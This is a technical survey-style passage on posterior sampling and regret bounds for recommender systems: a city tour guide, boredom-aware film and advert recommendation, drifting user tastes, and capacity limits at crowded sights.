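DS-PSRL's fixed schedule saves computation and also has a theoretical purpose. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari (2014), in *Bayesian Optimal Control of Smoothly Parameterized Systems*, had studied an algorithm called Lazy PSRL, which seems sensible because it changes its policy rarely, and only after learning a substantial amount. It tracks the accumulated information in a matrix and makes a new draw when the matrix's determinant has doubled. They stated that its regret grows roughly with √T, but the proof contained a mistake.

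The proof relied on the drawn and true values having the same distribution. This holds at the moment of the draw, but Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari also applied it to every later step, even though under their rule how long a draw is kept depends on data that arrive after it, and those data depend on the true value.

Osband and Van Roy showed the error with an example that has one state and one action. The reward is always 1 or always 0, with equal probability. The algorithm draws one of these values and draws again once it has received a reward of 1 or after 1,000 steps. If the truth is 1 and it drew 0, it corrects itself after one step. If the truth is 0 and it drew 1, it never receives a reward of 1, so it keeps the wrong value for all 1,000 steps. Each mismatch has a probability of ¼. Over 1,000 steps, the total drawn reward therefore exceeds the true total by ¼ × 1,000 − ¼ × 1 = 249.75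 on average, whereas the proof needed this average difference to be zero.

The algorithm in the example has no regret, since it has only one action to choose from. Osband and Van Roy refuted the argument for the theorem but not the theorem itself, which they proposed treating as a conjecture.

DS-PSRL avoids the problem because its schedule fixes how long each draw lasts, whatever the visitor does. In the one-state example, it would draw again at step 2, when the reward is already known, so mismatches in either direction would last one step and cancel out on average. The DS-PSRL paper, which Abbasi-Yadkori also co-wrote, mentions the gap in the earlier analysis. TSDE can end an episode based on the data, but it also caps the episode's length, and its proof can use that cap because it is known before each draw.

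### Other guarantees for posterior sampling

Several other theorems cover posterior sampling in MDPs. In the table, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and T is the total number of steps. H is the length of an episode in problems that restart regularly, and otherwise the limit on how much reward a bad starting state can lose. D, the diameter, is the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states furthest apart. Theocharous and colleagues report the results of Ouyang and colleagues, who proposed TSDE, and of Agrawal and Jia.

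| Result | Kind of regret | Setting | Growth, without constants and minor logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues, 2013 | Bayesian | Episodes of fixed length | HS√(AT) |
| Gopalan and Mannor, 2015 | Worst-case, with high probability | Process keeps returning to one reference state | log T |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2017 | Bayesian | No resets | HS√(AT) |
| Agrawal and Jia, 2017 | Worst-case, with high probability | No resets; every state reachable from every other | D√(SAT) |
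| Theocharous and colleagues, 2018 | Bayesian | No resets; one smooth parameter | CH√(C′T) |
| Goo and Hong, 2026 | Bayesian | Episodes; any prior | H√(SAT) |
| Goo and Hong, 2026 | Bayesian | Episodes; mixture of known models with d unknown weights | dH√T |

Agrawal and Jia later weakened their rate to DS√(AT). The original bound applies only when T is at least S⁵A, or about 9 × 10¹⁶ steps for a guide with 1,000 states and 88 possible suggestions.

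The logarithmic rate of Gopalan and Mannor grows the most slowly. After a million steps, log T is about 14, while √T is 1,000. However, the constant in front of log T depends on the particular MDP and reflects how easily the data can separate the true parameter from the alternatives. In the travel app, for example, if the true tiring rate is ¾, the best policy suggests only the park, which gives no information about that rate. The app can then rule out a rate of ¼ only by occasionally suggesting a museum when the park would be better.

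The theorem requires the best policy for every candidate parameter value to return the true process to a reference state, such as a tourist's hotel, because the algorithm draws a new parameter value there. Every transition that is possible under the true parameter must also be possible under every candidate.

### Why a user parameter is a correlated prior

If θ can be 1, 2 or 4, a prior over θ is a prior over three complete tables of transition probabilities. This prior is *correlated* because the entries in the tables rise and fall together, since a visitor who readily accepts advice about gardens also accepts it about markets. Some of the sharper analyses of posterior sampling assumed that the probabilities for different states and actions are independent, which excludes every model with a user parameter.

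Goo and Hong removed this restriction for problems that come in episodes, such as a series of day trips with ten suggestions each. Their optimal rate for posterior sampling holds however the entries of the table depend on each other. The proof was difficult because the guide plans with the model it has drawn, so errors in the model and errors in the predicted value of future states depend on each other. Goo and Hong separated the two kinds of error by comparing both the drawn model and the true model with the frequencies the guide has observed.

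Their general bound is no tighter when there is correlation, however, because it has to hold for the hardest prior. For a guide with 1,000 states, 88 suggestions and H = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term H√(SAT) falls below T after about 9 million steps. But the full bound also contains a fixed term of order S²AH², about 9 billion, so it becomes informative no earlier than the 2013 bound of Osband and colleagues.

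Their result for mixtures suits a user parameter better. The formula p^(1/θ) is not linear in θ, but a guide with three candidate values of θ can treat the three corresponding tables as the known models. Each visitor then has weight 1 on one table and 0 on the other two, and the prior covers only these three combinations. With d = 3 and H = 10, dH√T falls below T after about 900 steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The rewards must be known in advance, as they were in the Melbourne test.

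Some users have a state that varies continuously, like the level of engagement in the health app. Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026) study such problems in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*. They put a prior on the whole function that determines the next state and prove a Bayesian regret of order H√(γT), where γ is the information the data are expected to give about that function. A smoother function takes less information to learn.

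### When the prior is wrong

Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvari motivate Bayesian regret with mass-produced machines, whose small defects follow a regular pattern. Minimising Bayesian regret makes sense for a manufacturer who wants its controller to perform well on average and can tolerate a few bad units. A city guide's designers may be less willing to accept bad holidays for a few visitors, and they seldom know the distribution of θ among their visitors as well as a manufacturer knows the distribution of defects among its machines.

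A wrong prior makes the drawn and true values follow different distributions, so the first step of the proof fails, and the algorithm may never recover. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example of a bandit run for T rounds, in which every arm succeeds ¼, ½ or ¾ of the time. The safe arms succeed half the time. The risky arms each have a reasonable chance of being ¾ arms, but the algorithm's prior puts that chance at about 1/T². Thompson sampling tries a risky arm only if it draws ¾ as that arm's value. With ten risky arms and 1,000 rounds, the chance that it ever does so is at most about 1%. If one of them is a ¾ arm, the algorithm almost certainly loses ¼ per round in every round.

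*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out that standard worst-case guarantees for Thompson sampling assume a diffuse prior, one that spreads its probability widely enough for every arm to get enough trials. The danger is a prior that gives the best arm a very low probability of being best. *Priors Matter* (2025) notes that Thompson sampling also explores too little if its posterior narrows too fast and too much if it narrows too slowly.

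The damage from a wrong belief depends on whether the belief stops the city guide from collecting evidence. Suppose a visitor's true value is θ = 4, but the prior gives it odds of one to a million against θ = 1. If the guide keeps making suggestions with p = 0.1, the visitor's responses make the odds even after about 21 suggestions. If the guide stays silent whenever it draws θ = 1, it may never correct the prior during the visitor's stay.

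Some newer algorithms combine posterior sampling with optimism. Belomestny and colleagues report tight regret bounds for them even in the worst MDPs, so they are a safer choice when the designers distrust their prior. But the bounds still require the true MDP to be one that the model can represent.

### When the model family is wrong

The guarantees in the table apply only if some value of θ describes the visitor. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses Thompson sampling in the simplest case where this condition can fail, a bandit with two arms and two candidate models, both of which may be wrong. Rewards vary around each arm's average with the same known spread, so the evidence from an arm favours the model whose prediction is closer to that arm's true average.

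Suppose a city guide chooses between galleries and gardens, and its user model allows only two types of visitor, art lovers and outdoor types. The numbers are average ratings.

| | Galleries | Gardens |
|---|---|---|
| Model: art lover | 4 | 3 |
| Model: outdoor type | 2 | 4 |
| Anna, in truth | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Ben, in truth | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Anna and Ben both prefer gardens by 0.6 points. Anna's gallery ratings are closer to 4 than to 2, so each gallery visit makes her look more like an art lover. Her garden ratings are closer to 4 than to 3, so each garden visit makes her look more like an outdoor type. Dai and colleagues call this case *self-confirming*. The guide's probabilities eventually settle on one model, and chance and the prior determine which. If they settle on "art lover", the guide will send Anna to galleries forever and lose 0.6 points on each visit.

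Ben's gallery ratings, by contrast, are closer to 2 and suggest an outdoor type, while his garden ratings are closer to 3 and suggest an art lover. In this *self-defeating* case, whenever the evidence fairly strongly favours one model, the guide acts on it and collects evidence against it, so it never settles on either. In the long run the opposing evidence has to balance, which happens when one suggestion in five is a gallery. The guide then loses 0.12 points per suggestion on average, however much data it collects. An observer could easily mistake its changing suggestions for continued exploration or for changes in Ben's taste.

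Even with a wrong family, regret can grow more slowly than T. This happens if one model is closer to the truth for both arms, so that the posterior settles on it, and that model also recommends the better arm. Dai and colleagues studied larger families too, with any finite number of models and actions. They expect endless switching among all the models to become rarer as the number of models grows, so that the posterior usually settles on one model or keeps moving among a few. A designer who adds more types of visitor would then mostly face Anna's problem, in which the guide is confident, its suggestions are stable, and the data it collects don't lead it to change them.

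## Film genres and adverts that users tire of

People tire of a film genre when they see too much of it, and their interest usually returns after a break. A recommender that keeps showing someone's favourite genre therefore lowers the ratings it earns. Warlop, Lazaric and Mary (2018), in *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning*, modelled this effect as a parametrised MDP in which the state transitions are known exactly and the unknown parameters determine the rewards. In the city guide, by contrast, the designers set the rewards and θ affected where the visitor went next.

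### How recent showings change a rating

The state is the list of the last w recommendations. When the system recommends a genre, that genre joins the front of the list and the oldest entry drops out, so the next state is certain. For each genre, the model condenses the list into one number, the *recency*:

x = the sum of 1/τ over every τ from 1 to w for which the τ-th most recent recommendation was of this genre.

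With w = 5, a viewer whose last and third-last films were comedies has a comedy recency of 1 + 1/3, or 1.33. Five comedies in a row give 2.28. The expected rating of the next film in the genre is a polynomial in x:

rating = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x² + … + θ_d x^d

Each genre has its own d + 1 unknown coefficients. If d is 0, history doesn't matter and the model is an ordinary bandit.

Suppose w = 2 and a system chooses between documentaries, which a viewer always rates 3.0, and thrillers, which the viewer rates 4.2 − 2x.

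| Last two films | Thriller recency | Rating of a thriller now |
|---|---|---|
| Two documentaries | 0 | 4.2 |
| Thriller, then documentary | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Documentary, then thriller | 1 | 2.2 |
| Two thrillers | 1.5 | 1.2 |

A myopic policy goes back to thrillers after a single documentary, because the viewer would then rate a thriller 3.2 and another documentary 3.0. It then alternates between the two genres and averages 3.1. A policy that shows two documentaries between thrillers gets ratings of 4.2, 3.0 and 3.0, an average of 3.4, which is the best possible here. The second documentary is rated 0.2 stars lower than a thriller would have been that evening, but it raises the rating of the next thriller by a full star.

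Warlop and colleagues give a similar example with two actions. When the more popular action lost its appeal quickly, the myopic policy chose it 66% of the time and the optimal policy 57%. When boredom was mild, the two policies earned almost the same reward.

### What film ratings show

To test the model, Warlop and colleagues used MovieLens-100k, a public set of film ratings. They sorted each user's ratings by time and selected the four genres with more than 10,000 ratings. For each genre, they calculated the average rating at each level of recency, with w = 10. Ratings of comedies, action films and thrillers fell steadily as recency rose, while ratings of dramas rose at first and then fell.

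They then fitted polynomials of increasing degree. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the fitted curve accounts for.

| Genre | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Comedy | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Drama | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Thriller | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A straight line explains none of the variation for drama because the rise and the fall cancel out. R² cannot fall when a polynomial gains a term, so the increase from left to right is not in itself evidence for the model. But the gains nearly stop at degree four, which suggests a simple curve is enough.

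Warlop and colleagues suggest that viewers discover drama as they watch more of it and get bored only after too much. But people who have just rated several dramas are mostly people who like dramas, so the curve of average ratings could also rise because the viewers at high recency are different people from those at low recency. The data also record when someone submitted a rating, which may be long after they saw the film. A new member who rates thirty old favourites in one sitting looks like someone who watched them back to back.

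If the discovery effect is real, myopic recommenders will miss it. In a simulator that the team later built, the published coefficients predict about 2.75 stars for a drama if none of the viewer's last five films was a drama, about 3.6 if the last and third-last were, and about 3.4 if all five were. Every other genre starts at 3.1 or more, so a myopic policy would never show this viewer a first drama. A policy that plans ahead can accept one poor rating to reach the better ones. But such a policy also changes what the viewer enjoys, which is a greater concern when the recommender profits from the change.

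### LinUCRL step by step

LinUCRL adapts the optimistic method of Jaksch and colleagues to these rating curves. It repeats four steps:

1. For each genre, fit the curve's coefficients to the ratings collected so far, by least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients.
2. Raise each curve by a bonus that is large at recencies where the genre has few ratings and shrinks as ratings accumulate.
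3. Find the policy with the highest long-run average rating under the raised curves. The method is *value iteration*, which gives every state a value of zero and then repeatedly replaces it with the best available sum of the immediate rating and the next state's value.
4. Follow this policy until the number of ratings for some genre has doubled, then return to step 1.

For example, if the system has only shown a viewer comedies one at a time, its estimate for a fourth comedy in a row consists mostly of the exploration bonus. It will probably try a run of comedies, and the viewer's ratings will show whether they tire of them.

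With K genres, the regret after T recommendations is, with high probability, at most

K·w·log₂(8T/K) + 2c·√(2KT(d + 1)·log(1 + TL²/(λ(d + 1)))).

Here c is the largest multiplier in the bonus and grows roughly with √(d + 1), L limits the size of the powers of x, and λ is the penalty in step 1. The bound holds for all coefficients up to a known size, so it is a worst-case guarantee.

The first term is the reward lost by changing policies. The best policy in this MDP is a repeating cycle of genres, and after a change the system needs at most w recommendations to get the viewer's history into the new cycle. With ten genres and 2,000 recommendations, it changes policy at most about 106 times. The second term is the reward lost through optimism. At each step, the system loses at most the gap between the raised curve and the true one, and these gaps shrink fast enough that their sum grows only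 as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

Neither term depends on the number of states. With ten genres and a window of five, there are 100,000 possible histories, and each allows ten recommendations, so a system that learned every case separately would have to estimate a million average ratings. If d = 5, the ten curves have only 60 coefficients in total, a reduction like the one from the travel app's single θ. The system also has no transition probabilities to learn, because each history is a list of its own recommendations.

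Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for LinUCRL grows like (d + 1)√(KT) and falls below T after 360 recommendations. The corresponding bound for plain UCRL, w·S·√(KT) with S states, falls below T after 2.5 trillion. But the omitted constants are large. If individual ratings vary by about a star around their average and the other constants take ordinary values, the full bound for LinUCRL falls below the largest possible loss only after nearly 200,000 films.

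The amount of computation also still depends on the number of states. Step 3 goes through all 100,000 histories many times, and with a window of ten there would be ten billion.

### Tests in two simulators

The usual way to test a bandit algorithm on old data is to replay a log. The algorithm goes through the recorded visits and learns only from those where its choice matches the recorded one. This works when a response depends only on the item shown. If boredom matters, the previous w recommendations have to match too. In a log where ten genres appeared equally often at random, a given history of five films followed by a given sixth would turn up about once in a million steps. Warlop and colleagues therefore used their data to build simulators and ran the algorithms in those. (Estimating a long-run policy's value directly from logs takes other methods.)

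The film simulator had ten genres, a window of five and polynomials of degree five. Its coefficients came from ratings averaged over all users, except for each genre's starting value θ₀, which the team chose by hand to create varied tastes. The team compared LinUCRL with plain UCRL, which learns each state separately, and with LinUCB, an optimistic bandit algorithm that fits the same curves but always picks the genre that looks best for the next film. The team also calculated two benchmarks using the true coefficients, a myopic policy and the optimal one.

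The second simulator used 15 days of advert data from Criteo, an advertising company that was comparing two versions of a recommendation system, A and B. Users had seen both versions, in different proportions. A window of ten gave 1,024 possible histories, and the team estimated a separate click rate for each version after each history, without assuming that the rates followed a polynomial. The last two columns show how many more clicks each policy received than a policy that always showed A.

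| Policy | Films: average rating after 200 steps | Films: at the end (2,000 steps) | Adverts: gain over 2,000 steps | Adverts: gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always version B | – | – | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| UCRL | 3.330 | 3.327 | 46.5% | 46.0% |
| LinUCB | 3.284 | 3.430 | – | – |
| LinUCRL | 3.486 | 3.540 | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Myopic, knows the parameters | 3.538 | 3.536 | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Optimal, knows the parameters | 3.551 | 3.555 | 95.2% | 95.2% |

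Planning ahead helped very little in the film simulator. The optimal policy beat the informed myopic one by only 0.019 stars, while LinUCRL beat LinUCB by 0.11. The informed myopic policy would have closed nearly all of the gap between LinUCB and LinUCRL, so LinUCRL's lead must come mostly from learning faster. UCRL had fewer steps than states and never updated its policy.

Planning mattered more for the adverts, where the optimal policy earned 21% more clicks than the informed myopic one. LinUCRL's polynomial could not reproduce the simulator's click rates exactly, but the algorithm still overtook the myopic policy and by the end earned about 90% of the optimal number of clicks.

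Both simulators model one average user, so neither can show how a particular person would respond to a new sequence. The click rates may also reflect which users saw which version. If keen shoppers happened to see version B more often, then histories with many Bs have high click rates because of the shoppers, and a policy that creates such histories for everybody else would do worse than predicted. Learning would also be slow if each viewer needed a separate set of curves, as Warlop and colleagues suggest for future work, because 200 recommendations take more than six months at one film an evening.

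The reward in the advert test is a click, so the optimal policy stops showing an advert until people are ready to click on it again. Like the city guide's model, this one does not measure whether people were glad afterwards.

### When the system cannot see the boredom

LinUCRL calculates a viewer's boredom from its own list of recommendations, so it doesn't account for films watched elsewhere, such as three thrillers at a friend's house.

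Meshram, Gopalan and Manjunath (2016), in *Optimal Recommendation to Users that React*, treat interest as something that the system never observes. A user's interest in a song, for example, is either high or low. It drops to low after every play, and in each step without a play it recovers with probability q. The user always likes the song when interest is high, and likes it with probability r when interest is low. If other content earns λ per step, the best policy is to wait a fixed number of steps, k, between plays, where k maximises

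(λk + 1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)^k) / (k + 1).

With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, a user should hear the song after every three other items if interest recovers slowly (q = 0.3), and after every one if it recovers faster (q = 0.7). To set the wait, the system needs only the rate at which interest tends to recover, not whether it has recovered on a given day. Meshram and colleagues learn this rate by posterior sampling, with a new draw of q and r after every play. They prove a limit on how often the system uses the wrong waiting time, provided that the true pair of values is on a finite list of candidates.

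*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models satiation as a continuous level for each item, rather than treating interest as either high or low. Rewards fall by a smaller amount with each repetition and recover during a break. Like the recency model, these two models treat every item separately, so a run of thrillers can't make the viewer tired of horror films.

Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, allow such spillovers. If the vector u describes the recommended item and the vector x the user's hidden state,

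x(next) = Ax + Bu + noise, and reward = uᵀCx + noise.

The matrices A, B and C are unknown, and the system observes only the reward. The algorithm recommends at random for H steps, estimates how past items affect later rewards, and then commits to a sequence for the rest of the T recommendations. The random phase adds about H to the regret and the remaining estimation error adds about T/√H, so the regret grows like T^(2/3) when the two are balanced. Unlike the ten-trial rule for a new genre, the random phase gets longer as T grows, so the average regret per recommendation tends to zero. But with a million recommendations, a user would have to sit through about 10,000 random ones.

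Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, reduced the rate for the same model to √T. They assume that the effect of each recommendation fades geometrically, so a good long sequence is nearly the same as a good short block repeated. Their algorithm picks each block optimistically and updates its estimates after every block, with no random phase. In two synthetic examples it collected reward faster than the earlier algorithm, by a wider margin when the effects of past items lasted longer.

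Both guarantees compare the algorithm with the best sequence fixed in advance, which is a weaker benchmark than a policy that reacts to responses. The √T theorem also assumes that the algorithm can find the best block exactly, but Choi and colleagues show that finding the best sequence is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. One synthetic example had eight items and blocks of 44, so there were about 5 × 10³⁹ possible blocks.

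### Tastes that drift by themselves

Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, such as a new job or the time of year. The standard remedy is to forget old data, but this would be wrong for boredom, because a bored viewer's old ratings are still accurate about what they will enjoy after a break.

Ordinary regret is a poor measure when tastes drift. Suppose a viewer likes 80% of comedies and 40% of dramas for 500 evenings, and then the two percentages swap for another 500. A system that always shows comedies pleases the viewer 600 times. No single genre does better, so its regret against the best fixed choice is zero. A system that switched at the right moment would have pleased the viewer 800 times. *Dynamic regret* measures this shortfall of 200. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, define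 it as the expected value of

Σ (the best available item's expected reward under θₜ − the chosen item's expected reward under θₜ),

where the sum runs over all steps t and θₜ is the user's parameter vector at that step. The benchmark is the best item for the user's tastes at each moment.

The lowest achievable dynamic regret depends on how much the tastes change. The *path length* P measures this change as the sum of the distances between successive θₜ. In the example, two preferences each change once by 0.4, so P is about 0.57.

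Hu and colleagues analyse a simple method: restarting the learning algorithm every B steps. Within a block, they treat the drift as an error in a model with fixed tastes. Learning from scratch adds about √B of regret per block, or T/√B in total, and the drift within blocks adds about B·P in total. Setting B to about (T/P)^(2/3) balances the two and gives a dynamic regret of order T^(2/3)P^(1/3), which matches the known lower limit up to logarithms. The result also holds when the available items change at every step, as they do with adverts. Earlier methods of the same kind guaranteed only T^(3/4)P^(1/4) in that case.

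If tastes never stop drifting, P grows with T and the average loss does not approach zero. Ignoring constants, the best block length at a drift of 0.001 per step is about 100 steps, and the rate gives a loss of 0.1 per recommendation however long the system runs. The weaker rate gives 0.18. The designers also have to know P in advance or accept a larger bound.

Besides restarting, a system can use only a window of recent data, or give old data gradually less weight. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, report that the original proofs of the T^(2/3) rate for all three methods in linear bandits contained a gap, and that the repaired proofs give only T^(3/4). They also simplify the weighting method and extend it to two families of MDPs whose rewards and transitions both drift, where the guarantee is again of order T^(3/4).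 A model of a viewer who gets bored and also changes over time would need an MDP of this sort.

Some changes in user preferences follow a repeating pattern. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) divides the week into 35 periods, five for each day, and trains a neural network to produce the user preference parameters for each period. A language model also simulates user responses so that the system can learn from them before it serves real users. The table shows total reward as a multiple of the reward from random recommendations.

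| Algorithm | Short videos (KuaiRec) | Places in New York | Places in Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperBandit+, the new method | 5.08 | 8.49 | 14.00 |
| LinUCB, which assumes fixed tastes | 3.02 | 4.70 | 10.44 |
| DLinUCB, which discards old models | 2.22 | 4.07 | 7.96 |
| ADTS, which discards old data | 1.46 | 2.90 | 6.49 |

The two algorithms that forget did worse than the one that assumes fixed tastes, because they discarded what they had learned about Monday mornings before the next Monday. The video result is biased towards the new method, since Shen and colleagues created 16 weeks of data by resampling a single week, which makes every week alike. The New York and Tokyo data are better evidence because they are real check-ins over ten months. The regret theorem, which states the T^(2/3) rate, is less secure. Its proof uses a step from the analysis of a restarting algorithm that is among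 those with the gap, so the theorem may need the same correction. The theorem also covers a version that resets its parameters in every block, which the tested system does not do.

Tastes can also change in part. Someone who starts to prefer long answers from a chatbot still wants them to be accurate, and a system that forgets everything has to relearn both preferences. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose a bandit algorithm that forgets selectively. When its prediction error for a user exceeds that user's running average, the algorithm becomes less certain about the features involved in the mistake and explores them again, while keeping its confidence in the rest.

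The experiment with PEARL used ratings that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models, and simulated drift by reversing some users' preferences. On a 100-point scale, PEARL scored 4 points more than a greedy algorithm that also kept learning, and 3 to 10 points more than methods that forget everything at the same rate. With stable preferences, it did about as well as the greedy algorithm. A model that stopped learning before the change scored 48, below the 54 of random choice. But a sudden reversal suits PEARL because it produces large errors at once. When preferences drift gradually, the errors and their running average grow slowly together, so PEARL may have more trouble noticing the change.

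## Tourists of unknown types sharing crowded sights

The models so far serve each person separately, but visitors to a popular city who follow a guide's advice also take up room at the sights it recommends. If the guide sends every art lover to the same gallery at eleven o'clock, the gallery becomes too crowded to enjoy. *Capacity-aware Sequential Recommendations* (de Nijs, Theocharous and colleagues, 2018) extends the city guide to deal with this. In its model, each visitor belongs to one of a few hidden types, and each sight can hold only a certain number of people at a time. When a gallery has one place left, the guide has to choose between a visitor who almost certainly loves galleries and one whose reaction would teach it more.

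### Visitor types from photographs

The team again used photographs that tourists had taken in Melbourne. They grouped the tourists into types by the kinds of places they photographed and fitted a separate suffix tree for each type. A sight's value for each type is the relative frequency with which tourists of that type visited it. Each type also has its own propensity to listen.

The unknown parameter θ is now a label for the visitor's type, with a few possible values, and it determines both where the visitor tends to go and what they enjoy. In the original guide, refusing a museum could only count as evidence that the visitor ignores advice. Now it can also count as evidence that the visitor is an outdoor type. But the value of a sight for each type is based on where people of that type already go. If art lovers would enjoy a small museum that few of them have heard of, it gets a low value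 and the guide will seldom suggest it.

### Sharing out the places

Suppose 100 visitors arrive, 60 of type A and 40 of type B. A gallery visit is worth 0.9 to type A and 0.8 to type B, and a garden visit is worth 0.5 to both. The gallery holds 60 people. For now, suppose also that the guide knows every visitor's type and that all visitors follow its advice.

The planning method works with groups instead of individuals. For each type i it has a list of candidate policies j, and it decides how many visitors of that type, x(i, j), should follow each policy. It picks these numbers to maximise the total expected reward,

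Σ x(i, j) · V(i, j),

subject to two conditions:

- Σ x(i, j) · C(i, j, r, t) ≤ L(r) for every sight r and every time t.
- For every type i, the numbers x(i, j) add up to n · P(i).

Here V(i, j) is the expected reward of a type-i visitor under policy j, and C(i, j, r, t) is the probability that this visitor is at sight r at time t. L(r) is the capacity of the sight, n is the number of visitors and P(i) is the share of type i among them.

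There are far too many policies to list, so the method uses *column generation*, which adds policies only when they help. It starts with a short list, solves the problem above, and obtains a price λ(r, t) for each sight and time. The price is the reward that one more place there would add. For each type, the method then finds the policy that maximises

V − Σ λ(r, t) · C(r, t),

which is the reward minus the price of the places the visitor uses. It adds these policies to the list and solves again, until no new policy raises the total. Each type's planning problem stays as small as it would be for one visitor, because the prices carry all the information about crowding.

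In the example, any gallery price between 0.3 and 0.4 works. At 0.35, the gallery is worth 0.55 to type A and 0.45 to type B after subtracting the price, while the garden is worth 0.5 to both. All 60 type-A visitors therefore go to the gallery and all 40 type-B visitors go to the garden, for a total reward of 74.

When the types are hidden, de Nijs and colleagues combine this plan with posterior sampling. The guide solves the planning problem once at the start. It then draws a type for each visitor from that visitor's posterior, picks one of the policies planned for that type using the planned probabilities, and follows it for a fixed number of steps. After that it draws a type again from the updated posterior.

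The capacity limits hold only on average under this scheme. At the first draw, the guide assigns type A to each of the 100 visitors with a 60% chance. It therefore sends 60 people to the gallery on average, but more than 60 about 46% of the time. The early forecasts can also be wrong, because a mislabelled visitor may respond to advice differently from the type the guide drew. For small groups or doubtful priors, the team suggests solving the planning problem again after each draw, using the drawn types. That would fix the capacity problem but not the forecasts.

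### The question posterior sampling never asks

Some actions are useful mainly for what they reveal. The *value of information* of an action is the extra reward the system gets from later choices because of what it learned from that action.

Suppose a guide has 20 turns with a visitor who is equally likely to be of type A or type B. On each turn, the guide can recommend one of two items. The first gets a thumbs-up from type A 60% of the time and from type B 40% of the time, and the second does the reverse. The guide can also use one turn to ask a question, which gets no thumbs-up but reveals the type with certainty.

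A guide that asks first gets 19 × 0.6 = 11.4 thumbs-ups on average. A guide that uses posterior sampling never asks, because the question is not the best action for either type. It has to learn from the thumbs-ups, each of which changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5. If it samples a new type at every step, it picks the wrong item half the time at first and 26% of the time at the twentieth recommendation, and it gets 10.54 thumbs-ups on average. The best policy that never asks is to always choose the item that currently looks better, which gets 10.86.

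| Policy | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first, then recommend the right item | 2.40 | 5.40 | 11.40 |
| Always the item that looks better | 2.60 | 5.30 | 10.86 |
| Posterior sampling | 2.54 | 5.15 | 10.54 |

The question is worth asking only if enough recommendations remain to benefit from the answer. Asking beats the best policy that never asks when there are at least nine steps, and it beats posterior sampling when there are at least seven. Russo and colleagues describe a similar limitation in their tutorial. Ordinary posterior sampling does not account for the remaining time, but when someone will make fewer choices than there are options, sticking with the best of the first few is better than continuing to explore.

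One remedy is to value information directly. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) proposes choosing actions to minimize the ratio of squared expected regret to the information gained about which action is best. In the example, this rule would ask the question with a probability of about 14% at the first step. Unlike posterior sampling, it can select the question, but its choice depends only on the current step, so it ignores whether the visitor is staying for five more steps or fifty.

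### Planning over beliefs

de Nijs and colleagues' second algorithm plans for the whole visit. It treats the guide's belief, meaning its current probabilities for the types, as part of the state. Asking a question moves the guide to a state with a more certain belief, from which it can expect higher rewards, so an ordinary planning calculation shows whether the question is worth its cost. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards.

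The problem is hard because there are so many possible beliefs. With five sights, the guide can suggest one of them or stay silent, and the visitor can then be at any of the five. This gives 30 combinations per step, so after ten steps there can be up to 590 trillion histories, each with its own belief. Solving such problems exactly is intractable in general.

The algorithm therefore stops planning in detail once the guide is nearly sure of the type. From then on, it follows the best policy for one type until the visit ends. The expected loss from settling on type i at belief b is

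regret(b, i) = Σ over types j of b(j) · [V(j, best policy for j) − V(j, best policy for i)],

where V(j, π) is the reward that a type-j visitor would earn from policy π during the rest of the visit. The algorithm settles on the type with the smallest regret. In the two-item example, settling on either type at the start costs 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2 thumbs-ups. With ten steps left and 90% confidence in type A, settling on A costs 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2.

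The algorithm can also stop planning from a belief with high regret if that belief is unlikely to occur. For example, after an equal number of signs for each type, the guide is as uncertain as at the start, and its regret is still high. Such a history can be so rare that the guide's actions in it hardly matter. The less likely a belief is, the higher its regret must be for planning to continue. With the settings in the experiments, the algorithm continues from a belief with a 1% chance of occurring only if its regret exceeds 8% of the regret at the start. For a belief with a 0.5% chance, the regret must exceed the starting regret.

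This shortcut can lose some reward, but the algorithm can still calculate the average number of visitors at each sight exactly, because it can compute how each type would fare under each fixed policy. Column generation needs exact figures, since a plan based on wrong forecasts could overfill a gallery. Standard approximate solvers return values that may not match what their policies do.

### Tests with 50 and 5,000 simulated visitors

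The first test had five sights, three types and 50 simulated visitors. The team compared its two algorithms with SARSOP, a standard approximate solver for problems with hidden states, and stopped any calculation after 30 minutes. SARSOP quickly became too slow as visits got longer, even when the team made it plan less far ahead to save time.

Posterior sampling was nearly optimal when the guide could suggest only one sight at a time, and it took a fraction of the belief planner's running time. It did worse when the guide could also offer a choice of two sights, while the belief planner stayed close to optimal in both cases. The belief planner's running time barely grew once visits were longer than 20 steps.

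The two cases differ because of how the model treats a choice of two suggestions. The visitor responds as if the guide had suggested only the one they value more, so the guide can learn something about their type from the response. But the guide's reward is the average of the two suggestions' rewards, which is never more than the better one would earn alone. If the guide knew the type, it would usually suggest just that one. Like asking the question in the example, offering a choice helps the guide learn but is rarely the best action for any known type, so posterior sampling tends to neglect it.

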